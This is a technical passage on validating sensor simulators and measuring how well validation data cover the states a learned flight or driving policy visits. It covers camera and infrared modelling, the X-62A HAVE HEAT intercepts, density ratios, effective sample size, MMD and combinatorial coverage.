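A policy that relies on a camera, an infrared sensor or a radar needs a second model in its simulator, one that calculates what the sensor would observe. In the earlier equations the policy computed its command directly from the state. With a sensor in between, it computes the command from an observation q(x, w), where w stands for everything outside the aircraft, such as the target, the clouds and the sun:

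ẋ = f(x) + g(x)k(q(x, w)).

The aircraft's state x therefore affects what the policy observes as well as how the aircraft responds. When the policy turns the aircraft, it changes the range to the target, the background behind it and the *aspect angle*, the direction from which the sensor sees the target. When the aircraft banks, its own wing can block the view. A fast turn can also blur the picture. For example, a camera rotating at 20 degrees per second turns 0.1 degrees during a 5-millisecond exposure, which is about seven pixels if each pixel covers 0.25 milliradians. A stabilized mount removes much of this blur as long as it can keep up with the rotation.

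Many military policies receive a *track*, an estimate of the target's position and velocity built up from repeated detections, instead of a picture. If the policy makes a hard turn and the target leaves the sensor's view, the tracking software has to extrapolate the target's position. A target that then starts a 3 g turn will be about 60 metres from its extrapolated position after two seconds and about 370 metres after five. A policy trained in a simulator that keeps supplying the true position would not learn that its own hard turns can make the track inaccurate.

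### How a sensor error feeds itself

Suppose a car's policy estimates its distance y from the lane centre from a camera image, and steers back towards the centre at half the estimated distance per second. With correct images, ẏ = −0.5y, and the car halves its distance every 1.4 seconds. Suppose the simulated image becomes distorted as the camera leaves the recorded path, so that the policy estimates y − y²/2 instead of y. At 0.1 metres the estimate is off by 5 millimetres, which is too small to notice. At 2 metres the estimate is zero, so the policy stops correcting. From 2.1 metres it steers the wrong way, which makes the next image worse, and in less than five seconds the car is 4 metres out, although the same policy would have brought it back on a real road.

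Here the simulator makes a good policy look bad. An error such as a lane marking that is clearer in simulation than on the road would have the opposite effect, and training would tend to produce a policy that exploits it.

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey, overstates the problem when it says that closed-loop operation amplifies any gap between simulation and reality, since feedback also suppresses some errors, as Åström and Murray's examples showed. But the survey proposes a useful check, which is to compare the real and simulated sensor streams for matched states and measure the delay from sensor to command. For a learned policy, the matched states have to include those it reaches after leaving the recorded path.

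### Rebuilding a scene from a recorded drive

The best measurements come from driving, where developers turn recordings into simulated scenes, then move the virtual camera. One method, the *neural radiance field* or NeRF, trains a neural network to give the colour and density at any point in the scene. To draw a pixel, the software follows a ray from the camera and combines the colours along it. *Gaussian splatting* replaces the network with many soft-edged ellipsoids, each with a position, shape, colour and opacity. In both methods, an optimizer adjusts the scene until the rendered images match the recorded ones.

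Many different scenes can match the same recording. Suppose the optimizer places a patch of a parked car in the right direction but 25 metres away instead of 20. The patch looks correct from the recorded position. If the camera moves 3 metres sideways, the patch appears 0.6 metres out of place at the parked car's true distance, and the error grows in proportion to the shift. A recording made while driving straight contains little sideways movement from which to work out such depths. It also misses surfaces visible only from other viewpoints, so the software has to leave them blank or invent them.

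To measure the loss of quality, researchers need real images from both positions. Han, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Extrapolated Urban View Synthesis Benchmark*, found them in public driving datasets in which vehicles had passed the same place on different paths. They scored nine rendering methods by *peak signal-to-noise ratio*, a logarithmic measure of pixel error in decibels (dB), where higher is better. The average score fell from 20.7 dB on held-out images from the recorded path to 15.6 dB on images from another lane, which means the squared pixel error roughly tripled. When the camera's direction changed as well, as at a junction, the average fell from 20.4 dB to 14.2 dB.

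Lighting also differs between passes, which accounts for some of the error. Han and colleagues chose passes with similar light and also tried a method that learns each image's lighting separately. This method scored higher, but its score was still about 8 decibels lower in another lane than in the recorded one.

For *Para-Lane* (2025), Ni, Du and colleagues drove three parallel lanes at each of 25 sites. Standard Gaussian splatting scored 23.0 in the recorded lane, 17.1 in the next lane and 16.3 in the lane beyond that. The second and third lanes are about 3.5 and 7 metres from the recorded one, according to *RGE-GS* (2025), so most of the loss came in the first 3.5 metres. With the same number of images, scenes built from the lanes on both sides of the test lane scored 18.7, compared with 17.9 for scenes built from two lanes on the same side. A team that knows roughly where its policy will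 go should therefore record on both sides of that path.

### What a shifted view does to detection

Pixel errors matter only if they change what the policy does. Lindström, Hess and colleagues (2024), in *Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?*, tested this with three detectors, programs that find vehicles and other objects in camera images. They compared each detector's results on rendered images with its results on the real ones, on a scale where 100 means full agreement. The most robust detector scored 77 with the camera on the recorded path, 68 after a shift of 1 metre and 60 after 2 metres. All three had already received extra training to cope with the flaws of rendered images.

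No real images existed at the shifted positions, so these figures combine two effects. The rendering gets worse, and the detector may also be less reliable from unusual viewpoints, even on real images. A correct simulator should reproduce the second effect.

Lindström and colleagues found signs of it in a model that maps lane markings and road edges. Its accuracy score fell from 24.6 to 5.2 when the cameras were rotated 90 degrees. After training on rendered images from rotated cameras, it scored 17.3 with the same rotation. The model may partly have learned to ignore rendering flaws, but its score on real images also rose slightly, from 26.6 to 27.5, so it probably learned something about roads too.

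Kang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Instant LiDAR*, ran a similar test with lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. They rebuilt six recorded drives with several methods, moved the sensor 3 metres to the left and ran the same vehicle detector on each result. The scores below are average precision, where 1 is perfect.

| | Frames used to build the scene | Unused frames from the same path | Sensor moved 3 m left |
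|---|---|---|---|
| Real scans | 0.692 | 0.671 | none available |
| NuRec | 0.569 | 0.445 | 0.247 |
| LiDAR-GS | 0.501 | 0.439 | 0.341 |
| SplatAD | 0.430 | 0.438 | 0.258 |
| LiDAR-EVS | 0.399 | 0.419 | 0.357 |
| Instant LiDAR | 0.516 | 0.524 | 0.434 |

NuRec, NVIDIA's reconstruction software, had the best score on the frames used to build the scene and the worst after the shift. On frames from the recorded path that weren't used to build the scene, it still narrowly beat the three other methods that optimize each scene separately. A team choosing among those four by testing along the recorded path would have picked the least accurate one for a policy that changes lanes. The difficulty of the shifted viewpoints can't by itself explain the reversal, because every method was tested on the same ones. The sample is small, however, with only 24 unused frames.

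### Paths that a policy chose

Researchers chose the shifts in these tests, whereas *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) used paths that driving policies had produced in closed loop. It compared NuRec with OmniDreams, a model that generates video from a first frame and a map of the road and traffic. The team replayed each path through both simulators and sorted the videos by average distance from the recorded drive. The two simulators had similar visual quality near the recorded path, but farther away NuRec's quality fell sharply while OmniDreams's fell much less.

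The quality measure, FVD, compares the overall statistics of simulated and real videos, so a generated car that looked real but stood in the wrong place might hardly affect it. *Drive2Gauss* (2026), which tested shifts of up to 4 metres, gives the same warning about such measures. The result therefore shows that OmniDreams produces more plausible video off the path, but not that the video matches what a policy would have seen on the real road.

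The team also ran four policies in both simulators on 501 scenes, and the policies ranked in the same order by total collisions and road departures. The team counted only incidents that happened within 4 metres of the recorded path, arguing that NuRec is a strong stand-in for reality at such distances. Kang and colleagues' results cast doubt on this, since NuRec's vehicle detection score fell by more than half at 3 metres. However, their test used lidar while the OmniDreams comparison used cameras, and many of the cars may have stayed much closer to the path than 4 metres. Even so, the matching rankings show only that the two simulators agree with each other, which doesn't establish that either matches reality.

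### Infrared and radar signatures

Military simulators often use a *signature table*, which lists how strongly a target emits infrared or reflects radar when seen from various angles. The simulator interpolates for angles between the entries. Published measurements of how well this works for a learned policy are lacking, but we can use basic physics to predict where it is likely to fail.

Radar reflections from different parts of an aircraft interfere with each other. For two equal reflectors a distance L apart, viewed almost at right angles to the line between them, the combined reflection goes from one peak to the next when the viewing angle changes by λ/(2L) radians, where λ is the radar's wavelength. With a wavelength of 3 centimetres and reflectors 10 metres apart, that is less than a tenth of a degree, so a table of reflection strengths with one entry per degree would skip about a dozen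 peaks between entries. If two neighbouring entries both fell on peaks, interpolation would give four times the strength of a single reflector at every angle between them. The true strength averages only twice that of a single reflector and falls to zero at some angles.

A simulator can avoid this by storing an average for each range of angles and adding random fluctuations. Engineers then have to validate the average, the spread and how quickly the signal fluctuates as the angle changes.

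Infrared signatures are usually smoother, but they can change abruptly where the airframe begins to hide hot engine parts. Suppose a table gives a target an intensity of 400 units from directly behind and 40 units from 45 degrees off the tail. At 30 degrees, interpolation gives 160, but if the tail surfaces already hide the engine nozzle there, the true value may be about 40. In clear air, an infrared signal weakens with the square of the distance, so this fourfold overestimate doubles the range at which the simulated sensor detects the target. A radar echo weakens with the fourth power, so the same error would increase the detection range by about 41 percent.

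These errors matter for training because policies can learn to choose their aspect angle. Army Recognition reports that Have Remy's agent aggressively changed the aircraft's aspect relative to the simulated missile threat. If a threat simulation's signature table contained one falsely low entry, training would reward an agent for showing that side of the aircraft to the enemy. There is no published information on whether the Have Remy simulation used a signature table.

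The policy's path also affects how well it can measure range. A single infrared sensor measures direction, so the aircraft has to move sideways to triangulate the distance. For a stationary target, the range error is roughly R²σ/b, where R is the range, σ the angle error in radians and b the sideways distance flown. At 20 kilometres with an angle error of 0.1 milliradians, the range error is about 80 metres after the aircraft moves 500 metres sideways and 800 metres after it moves 50. A policy that flies straight at the target gets almost no range information from triangulation. Two aircraft can share their measurements instead. *Lockheed Martin Demonstrates Legion IRST Networking with Pod-to-Pod Data Link* (D'Urso, 2026) describes a test in which linked infrared pods on two F-16s made such ranging almost instant.

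A validation set for an infrared or radar model would therefore have to vary several conditions that the policy affects.

| Condition | Effect on the sensor | What to vary |
|---|---|---|
| Aspect angle | Hot parts and strong reflectors come into view or disappear | Angle around, above and below the target, in small steps where the signature changes quickly |
| Range | The signal weakens | Distance, and humidity for infrared |
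| Background and sun | Clutter and glare cause missed or false detections | Sky, cloud and ground behind the target, at several sun angles |
| The aircraft's own attitude and turn rate | The airframe hides the target, or the sensor cannot keep up | Bank angle and turn rate, in steady and abrupt turns |
| Time since the last detection | The track becomes less accurate | Gaps of different lengths, with the target flying straight and turning |

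The target's throttle setting matters too, especially for infrared. Testers have to vary the conditions in combination, as with the tests of vehicle dynamics. One pass by the target can cover many combinations of range and angle because both change continuously, but the background and throttle may stay the same throughout.

### The HAVE HEAT flights

In April 2026, the Air Force's test pilot school and Lockheed Martin flew the X-62A with a live infrared sensor, the Legion Pod, in the HAVE HEAT programme. An AI agent used the pod's data to steer the aircraft towards a real T-38 jet trainer and into a tactical intercept position. The agent made 27 intercepts in eight flights, according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026).

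DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* notes that earlier tests of the X-62A relied heavily on simulated sensor inputs. In the aircraft's earlier mock dogfight with a crewed F-16, the two jets exchanged data directly throughout, according to TWZ's *X-62A Toting Infrared Search And Track Pod Used Its AI ‘Brain’*. HAVE HEAT showed that an agent can complete intercepts despite the noise, delays and gaps of a real sensor. If the agent trained on simulated infrared data, that simulation was at least good enough for these 27 intercepts.

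The flights provide little public evidence about the accuracy of any sensor simulation. Lockheed Martin says the objective included validating the whole cycle from simulation to flight, but it gives no comparison of simulated and real sensor data. It also does not report the aspect angles, ranges, backgrounds, number of lost tracks or number of intercepts the agent attempted. Even if every attempt succeeded and the attempts were independent, 27 successes would be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 10 percent under the same conditions.

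An intercept is also an easy test, because the agent can correct an early error in the target's position as it closes in. The agent probably keeps the target ahead of the aircraft most of the time, whereas in a dogfight or when evading a missile it would often turn away and could lose track of the target. The sensor recordings would be a better test than the count of intercepts. If both aircraft logged their positions, engineers could feed those positions into the sensor model and compare its detections, angles and track losses with the pod's.

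The X-62A's next sensor is a radar, and the agents may control it as well as receive its data. A 2024 Air Force request described software that could process raw radar data and operate the radar in experimental modes that humans cannot use, according to The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (2026). Recordings from crewed flights would not include those modes, so engineers would need new flights to validate a simulation of them.

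## Measuring how well validation data cover the policy's states

Coverage is how well the validation data represent the states and actions that a given policy visits. Most ways of measuring it come from statistics and from *offline reinforcement learning*, in which an algorithm learns from recorded data alone. Little published work applies them to flight simulators, so much of the comparison here relies on the earlier two-region example. In that example, 99 percent of the validation data lie in region A (ordinary flight) and 1 percent in region B (near the stall), while the policy spends 60 percent of its time in A and 40 percent in B. Suppose the validation data contain 10,000 recorded *transitions*, each consisting of a state, a command and the next state.

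### Ranges and hulls

The simplest check passes a state if each of its variables lies between the lowest and highest values recorded for that variable in the validation data. This takes almost no computation, but it doesn't account for how much data lies between those extremes or which values occur together. In the two-region example, every state the policy visits passes.

Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, show how misleading this can be. Their team at the German Aerospace Center examined 1.97 million rows of simulated encounters between aircraft. The difference in altitude between the two aircraft spanned 93 percent of its intended range, and 90 percent of the bins within that range contained data. But most of the data lay within 500 feet of zero, in a range that ran to 2,800 feet on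 either side. The team compared the data with the intended distribution using the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*,

Σ P log(P/Q),

where P is the intended share of each bin and Q is the share in the data. The result was 1.04, and the team treats anything above 0.5 as a failure. It had to assume the intended distribution, a normal curve, because it had no operational data. For a policy, P would be the policy's occupancy. Stefani and colleagues also compare one variable at a time, which would miss the untested combinations of speed and pull described earlier.

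A *convex hull* check takes combinations into account. The hull is the smallest convex set that contains all the data points, and a state x lies inside it if

x = Σ λᵢxᵢ, with every λᵢ ≥ 0 and Σ λᵢ = 1,

where the xᵢ are the recorded states. A standard optimization program can test this. The hull has no holes, though, even where the data do. If a team has recorded ordinary flight below 12 degrees angle of attack and deep stalls above 40, the hull includes everything between, which is where the aerodynamics change fastest. A single stray measurement can also enlarge it greatly. *Obey validity limits of data-driven models* (2020) therefore calls membership of the hull necessary for a data-driven model's validity but not sufficient.

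With many variables, the hull has the opposite fault. According to *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (2024), some researchers argue that with about 100 variables or more, a new sample almost never falls inside the hull of the existing ones. Extra variables affect the range check much less. With 10,000 independent samples of 100 independent variables, a new sample from the same distribution would pass the range check about 98 percent of the time. The range check would therefore usually count such a sample as covered when the hull check would not.

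### Distance to the nearest measurement

Engineers can instead measure how far each policy state is from the nearest recorded one:

D(x) = minᵢ √(Σⱼ ((xⱼ − xᵢⱼ)/cⱼ)²),

where j runs over the variables and cⱼ is the unit chosen for each. Atamturktur, Egeberg and colleagues, in *Defining coverage of an operational domain using a modified nearest-neighbor metric*, use this idea to judge how well a set of validation experiments represents the conditions in which people will use a model. Unlike the hull, the distance reveals holes in the data.

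The distance depends on the units. If the unit is the recordings' typical spread in angle of attack, and that spread is 2 degrees, a recorded state that differs from the policy's state by 3 degrees is 1.5 units away. If the unit is half a degree, the same recorded state is 6 units away. The smaller unit would make sense near a stall if the simulator's error changed noticeably over half a degree. The distance also ignores how many measurements are nearby, so one stray measurement makes everything around it look covered.

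Engineers then have to decide how far from the data is too far. *Towards certification* (2024) describes a validation procedure for machine learning in industry that compares each new point's distance with the distances between neighbouring training points, and flags the point if its distance falls outside the middle 95 percent of them. With flight data this would be far too strict, because the nearest neighbour of a recorded state is usually the state recorded a fiftieth of a second earlier. Engineers should compare each state only with states from other flights. Even then, if the data are sparse everywhere, the usual spacing is wide and the test becomes lenient.

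Distances also become less informative as variables are added. If the variables are independent and each is scaled to a standard deviation of 1, the squared distance between two random states averages 2d, where d is the number of variables. Shifting one variable, such as the angle of attack, by 3 standard deviations in one of them adds 9 to that average. With two variables, the average squared distance rises from 4 to 13, and the distance rises by 80 percent. With 1,000 variables, the average squared distance rises from 2,000 to 2,009, and the distance rises by about 0.2 percent, which is too little to distinguish the unusual angle from ordinary variation in the other 999 variables. With 1,000 variables, the nearest of 10,000 states is also only about 7 percent closer than an average one.

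Real states are less extreme than this because their variables are related. An aircraft's pitch rate, load factor and angle of attack move together, so states described by 50 numbers may vary in far fewer than 50 independent directions. Distances can then still be informative. In Singh's ANYmal audit, the policies that fell had strayed several times further from the training data than the developers' policy had.

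### The density ratio and its maximum

The *density ratio* is how much more often a policy visits a state and action than the validation data do:

w(s,a) = d(s,a)/μ(s,a),

where d is the policy's occupancy and μ is the distribution of the validation data. In region A it is 0.60/0.99, or about 0.61, and in region B it is 0.40/0.01, or 40. Each recorded transition near the stall has to stand for 40 of the policy's.

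This makes the ratio directly useful for the simulation lemma, which needs the average error under the policy. Multiplying each measured error by its ratio before averaging gives

0.99 × 0.61 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 40 × 0.2 = 0.081,

the policy's average error, calculated entirely from validation data. If the individual errors are not available, the largest ratio still gives a limit, because the policy's average error cannot exceed that ratio times the average error on the data. Here the limit is 40 × 0.003, or 0.12.

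Researchers call the largest ratio the *concentrability coefficient*. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) defines it for a single policy as the smallest C for which d(s,a)/μ(s,a) ≤ C everywhere. An older version takes the largest value over all policies. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this version is much more demanding because the data must cover everything any policy could reach. A policy that always stayed in region B would have a ratio of 100 there, so the all-policy coefficient is at least 100.

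The single-policy version is enough for a team checking one finished policy, but a team that will keep training in the simulator needs a broader one, since training will try many policies. As a compromise, Dann and colleagues suggest making the simulator accurate in the states that near-optimal or adversarial policies visit.

Because the coefficient is a maximum, a single rarely visited state can determine it. If a policy spends a millionth of its time in a state with no data, the coefficient is infinite, even though that state can barely affect the average score. The state might still affect the crash rate. Two other numbers are therefore worth reporting: the share of time the policy spends in states with no data, and the share it spends in states where the ratio exceeds some limit.

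The ratio may also not exist. Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support*, distinguish three problems: the data may miss a region entirely, they may be too sparse there, or the two distributions may lie on different surfaces within the space. The third is easy to overlook with learned policies. A deterministic policy and a pilot with fixed habits might fly through the same states without ever giving exactly the same command. Engineers have to group similar states and commands into cells before they can compute a ratio, and its value depends on the cells' size. The cells should be small enough that the simulator's error is roughly constant within each one.

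### Effective sample size

The *effective sample size* (ESS) expresses unevenness in the ratios as a loss of data:

ESS = (Σwᵢ)²/Σwᵢ².

As a fraction of the data this equals 1/(1 + CV²), where CV is the standard deviation of the ratios divided by their mean, as *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) notes in a paper about evaluating language models. In the two-region example the fraction is

1/(0.99 × 0.61² + 0.01 × 40²) = 0.061,

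so the 10,000 transitions count as roughly 610. If measurement noise is the same in both regions, an estimate of the policy's average error is about four times less precise than it would be with 10,000 transitions from the policy itself.

Even 610 may be too high. Only 100 transitions are near the stall, in region B, and the policy would produce that many there in 250 steps. If all the noise is in region B, the data are equivalent to only 250 transitions from the policy. The 100 transitions are also unlikely to be independent. At 50 steps a second, they could all come from a single two-second stall, on one afternoon with one fuel load. A coverage report should therefore give the number of separate flights as well as the number of transitions.

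*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests an ESS of at least 200, and *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) cites a common rule that the ESS should be at least 10 percent of the data. The two-region data meet only the first threshold. The absolute ESS matters more for precision, because adding irrelevant recordings of ordinary flight lowers the percentage without making the estimate worse.

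The loss is far greater if analysts reweight whole runs instead of single transitions. The ratio for a run is the product of the ratios at each step, so unevenness compounds. Chen, Zhuang and colleagues show that if the steps are independent, the average squared ratio for a run is the average for one step raised to the power of the number of steps. A value of 1.02 per step, which means nearly perfect overlap, becomes about 400 million after 1,000 steps, or 20 seconds of flight. The same problem appears in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, where records of 44,894 stroke patients had an effective sample size of about 94 when used to evaluate a learned treatment policy. Comparing occupancies avoids the compounding but ignores the order of events within a run.

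A low ESS is a reliable warning of poor coverage, but *Advances in Importance Sampling* (2021) points out that a high ESS is only weak evidence of good coverage. *Beyond Effective Sample Size* (2026) explains that a high value shows only that the weights are not concentrated on a few samples. Suppose the 10,000 transitions included none from region B, where the policy spends 40 percent of its time. Every recorded transition would then have the same ratio, 0.6, and the ESS would be 10,000, its maximum. The average ratio would still reveal the gap. With full coverage the ratios average 1, so an average of 0.6 shows that the policy spends 40 percent of its time in states missing from the data. This check no longer works if software has rescaled the weights to average 1.

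Smaller mismatches can also make the data's coverage look better than it is. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (2018) found that the usual formula overestimated the true effective sample size in tests where the data and the target had different means, and that the overestimate grew with the difference between the means.

### A classifier that tells the two apart

With more than a few variables, engineers cannot count visits cell by cell. They can instead train a *classifier*, a program that sorts examples into groups, to tell the policy's transitions from the validation data. If the classifier sees equal numbers of each and gives a transition the probability c of coming from the policy, the density ratio is

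w = c/(1 − c).

A perfect classifier for the two-region example would give 0.976 in region B and 0.377 in region A, which convert back to ratios of 40 and 0.61.

The method needs samples from both sources but no formula for either distribution. Because a classifier can memorize its training examples, the ratios must be calculated on data not used for training. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* recommends splitting the data into parts and using each in turn as the test set. It also recommends capping extreme ratios, which steadies the estimate but hides the worst gaps.

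The classifier's accuracy is a poor guide to coverage. In the two-region example, the best possible accuracy is 69.5 percent, which seems to indicate substantial overlap. A weak classifier can also miss a real difference, so near-chance accuracy is reassuring only if the same classifier can detect gaps that the engineers deliberately made in the data.

A strong classifier can fail in a different way, because the policy's transitions usually come from the simulator and the validation data from the aircraft. It can tell them apart by sensor noise, rounding or a slightly different sampling rate, and so report almost no overlap even if the policy flies exactly like the pilot. One control is to replay the pilot's manoeuvres in the simulator and train another classifier to tell those replays from the original recordings. If it succeeds easily, the first classifier's ratios partly reflect the difference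 between simulation and reality.

*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* combines several of these quantities into a pass-or-fail test. At each step of a run, the ESS must be at least 200 and the 99th percentile of the ratios at most 30. The test also requires the 95th percentile of the *leverage scores*, which are high for data points that have few others like them, to be at most 0.5. The survey describes these limits as practical defaults and notes that such coverage estimates still lack rigorous confidence intervals.

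Percentiles taken over the validation data can miss a region that the policy visits often but the data barely cover. If region B held 0.9 percent of the data instead of 1 percent, its ratio would be 44, but the 99th percentile would be 0.61 because more than 99 percent of the data lie in A. The ESS would be about 550. Leverage scores would also be tiny if region were their only variable. A team that pooled its transitions and applied these limits would pass a policy that spends 40 percent of its time in a region with 90 measurements. Teams should instead take the percentile over the policy's states, 40 percent of which have a ratio of 44.

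### Maximum mean discrepancy

*Maximum mean discrepancy*, or MMD, compares two sets of samples without estimating a ratio. It uses a *kernel* k(x,y), a function that is large when x and y are similar and small when they are not. If x and x′ are independent samples from the policy, and y and y′ are independent samples from the data, then

MMD² = E[k(x,x′)] + E[k(y,y′)] − 2E[k(x,y)].

The result is zero when the distributions match and, for many common kernels, only then. With a kernel that is 1 for two states in the same region and 0 otherwise, the two-region example gives a squared MMD of 0.52 + 0.98 − 1.196 = 0.304, so the MMD is 0.55.

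MMD is easy to compute and works directly on transitions, but the result depends on the kernel's width. If the kernel is too wide, all transitions look similar, and if it is too narrow, nearly all of them look different. MMD is also not very sensitive to rare states. Because it is symmetric, a large value might mean that the policy visits states where there are no data, or only that the data include many manoeuvres the policy never flies, which does no harm.

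Analysts often convert such a measure into a significance test, but with plentiful data these tests again detect differences too small to matter. Stefani and colleagues ran a chi-squared test on a variable that was almost uniform by design, and it failed whatever number of bins they used. The size of the difference is more informative than whether the test passes. If analysts do run a test, they should shuffle whole flights between the two groups, because shuffling single transitions would treat neighbouring moments as independent evidence.

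### Combinatorial coverage

Defence testers have developed a measure based on counting combinations. *Combinatorial coverage* divides each variable into ranges and asks what share of the possible combinations of t variables appears in the data. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) adapted it to compare two datasets. In the notation of Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, the set difference is

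SDCCᵗ(T,S) = |Tᵗ \ Sᵗ|/|Tᵗ|,

where Tᵗ is the set of t-way combinations in one dataset and Sᵗ the set in the other. If T holds the policy's transitions and S the validation data, the result is the share of the policy's combinations that nobody has tested. In the earlier example of speed and pull, it is 0 for single variables and one half for pairs, because two of the policy's four pairs never occurred in the recordings.

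Considering only pairs or triples of values greatly reduces the number of cases to cover. The earlier example has 15,625 combinations of six variables, but only 375 pairs and 2,500 triples. According to *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification Error* (Cody and Freeman, 2023), testers of ordinary software accept this reduction because most faults involve only two to four interacting factors. Simulator errors may not follow the same pattern. An error could appear only when low speed, high angle of attack, large sideslip and full stick occur together, and data that cover every pair might never include that case.

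The measure also doesn't account for how much time the policy spends in each combination. In the speed example, the two missing combinations are half of those the policy visits but make up 80 percent of its flight time. In the two-region example, the set difference is zero because one measurement in a cell counts as much as a thousand. Weighting each combination by the policy's occupancy would largely fix this.

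Cody and colleagues tested the measure on a network trained to recognize upright handwritten digits and then shown rotated ones. As the rotation increased from 15 to 90 degrees, accuracy fell from 95 to 17 percent, and the share of the original combinations missing from the rotated images rose steadily from 4 to 28 percent. For validation, however, the useful quantity is the share of combinations in the rotated images that were missing from the original data. That share went from 7 to 9 percent and never exceeded 10, so it gave almost no warning of the drop in accuracy.

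Sorting individual images worked better. At 45 degrees, the network recognized 49 percent of images whose combinations had all appeared in training, compared with 18 percent of the others. The correlation between coverage and error depended on the choice of variables, and it disappeared when one variable that depended on rotation was left out.

Cody and Freeman then tried learned variables on six other datasets. The learned variables separated correct from incorrect classifications better than the original variables in 10 of 18 comparisons, and worse in 3. These results may be unfairly favorable to the learned variables, because the software that learned them had access to the test examples.

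The Pentagon's operational test office has sponsored research on such measures, according to *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Continuously Evolving Systems* (Freeman, Kerr and colleagues, 2023). NIST (2021), the US standards agency, lists validating autonomous systems as one application of these measures, but introduces its software as research tools. Cody and colleagues experimented on classifiers, so their results are only indirect evidence about simulators.

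### What the measures do with thin and missing data

The measures give very different results for the same gap in coverage. The table compares the two-region example with two variations in which region B has no data.

| | Policy 40% in B, data 1% in B | Policy 40% in B, no data in B | Policy 1% in B, no data in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of policy time with no data | 0% | 40% | 1% |
| Largest density ratio | 40 | infinite | infinite |
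| ESS, as a share of the data | 6% | 100% | 100% |
| Best classifier accuracy | 69.5% | 70% | 50.5% |
| MMD | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.01 |
| Set difference, by region | 0% | 50% | 50% |

Classifier accuracy and MMD barely differ between thin data and no data, and both barely respond to the rare visits in the last column. The ESS improves when the data get worse. The first row and the ESS work well together because the first row identifies regions that nobody has tested and the ESS shows how thin the data are in the rest.

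### Which variables to compare

All of these results depend on which variables count as the state. The full state and action are the safest choice in principle, because together they determine what the aircraft does next. But they include many variables that don't affect the simulator's error, such as the aircraft's position over the ground, and each extra variable makes the data look sparser.

Physical features are usually better. For a flight model, engineers can start with the inputs to its aerodynamic tables, such as angle of attack, sideslip, Mach number and control surface positions, then add turn rates and recent commands. If two situations have the same features but clearly different simulator errors, a variable is missing. For example, a team that left out the weapons carried under the wings might wrongly conclude that flights without weapons covered a policy that flies with heavy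 missiles.

The policy's internal *activations*, the numbers its network computes between observation and command, can be a misleading alternative for measuring coverage, although they compress a camera image into a manageable list and reflect what the policy responds to. A policy that cannot observe its angle of attack, like the one in Search's experiment, may have nearly identical activations in ordinary flight and near a stall. A new position of the opponent can also change the activations completely without affecting the flight model's accuracy.

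Activations are therefore better suited to checking whether a sensor simulator's images affect the policy in the same way as real ones. Using activations also requires access to the network. Cody and colleagues measure coverage on inputs and outputs partly because, they note, governments often buy machine-learning models without the rights to inspect them.

Engineers can compare candidate sets of variables using data they already have. They leave out some flights, calculate how well the remaining flights cover them under each set, and check whether the simulator's error is larger or more variable where coverage is poor. If it is neither, that set is of little use for predicting error.

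### Using the simulator to judge its own coverage

Before the first flight, the policy's occupancy comes from the simulator being validated, so an error in the simulator can hide a gap in coverage. Suppose the simulated nose drops at the first sign of a stall, when the real one would keep rising. The policy then spends 1 percent of its time in region B in simulation but 40 percent in real flight. Because of this error, comparing the simulated occupancy with the validation data gives density ratios of exactly 1 and an ESS of 100 percent, which indicate perfect coverage.

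This circularity has a limit. A simulated and a real flight that begin identically can separate only at a state and action that the simulated policy also visits, so the error that separates them must lie within the simulated occupancy. The simulation lemma makes this precise. If each step in region B earns a reward of 1 and every other step earns 0, the lemma gives

|d_real(B) − d_sim(B)| ≤ γ/(1 − γ) × average total variation under d_sim,

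where d(B) is the share of discounted time in B. With γ = 0.9, the multiplier is 9. To hide a difference of 39 percentage points, the simulator would need an average error of at least 0.043 along its own flights. The validation data in the example show an average of 0.003, which allows a difference of less than 3 points. A simulator tested thoroughly along the policy's simulated flights, with the policy's own commands, therefore gives a good estimate of where the policy really goes.

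The protection weakens quickly over longer horizons. With γ = 0.99, the same average error of 0.003 allows a difference of 30 points. The protection also fails where simulated flights pass through states without data, because the average error is then unknown. Simulated occupancy is therefore most likely to mislead when coverage is poor, when the closed loop amplifies small errors, or when a simulated opponent behaves unlike a real one. A coverage gap found in simulation is still worth acting on, but there may be others that the simulation doesn't reveal.

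Katdare, Jiang and Driggs-Campbell, in *Marginalized Importance Sampling for Off-Environment Policy Evaluation*, correct simulated occupancy with real data from other policies. They split the density ratio into two factors:

d_real/μ = (d_sim/μ) × (d_real/d_sim).

A program can learn the first factor directly from samples of simulated flight and real data. The second factor should be close to 1 if the simulator is good. The method estimates it from a balance condition: apart from starts and discounting, a policy must arrive in each state as often as it leaves. It searches for the correction that makes this condition hold when the next states come from real transitions.

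On a real robot arm, the corrected estimate of performance had a mean squared error about 60 percent lower than the simulator's. Three related methods that did not use the simulator had errors about three times the simulator's. The correction reduced error more in tests where one simulator took the place of the real system, including by a factor of about 40 for a cart balancing a pole. But the method's error bound grows with the largest value of d_sim/μ, so the method helps little with states missing from the real data.

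Real runs of the policy provide more direct evidence. Engineers can compare the states in these runs with those in simulated runs of the same policy and look for regions that only the real aircraft entered. Adding the real runs to the validation data also limits the density ratio. If n representative transitions from the policy join N others, no ratio can exceed (N + n)/n, because the data now include the policy's occupancy. Adding 500 transitions to the 10,000 caps the ratio at 21. In the two-region example, the largest ratio falls from 40 to 14, and the ESS rises from about 610 to 1,760.

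*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* gives an example with a similar result. A policy on a small grid fails the coverage test when the data are 5,000 runs of random movement, which give an effective sample size (ESS) of 74. Adding 200 runs based on the policy itself raises the ESS to 312, and the policy passes.

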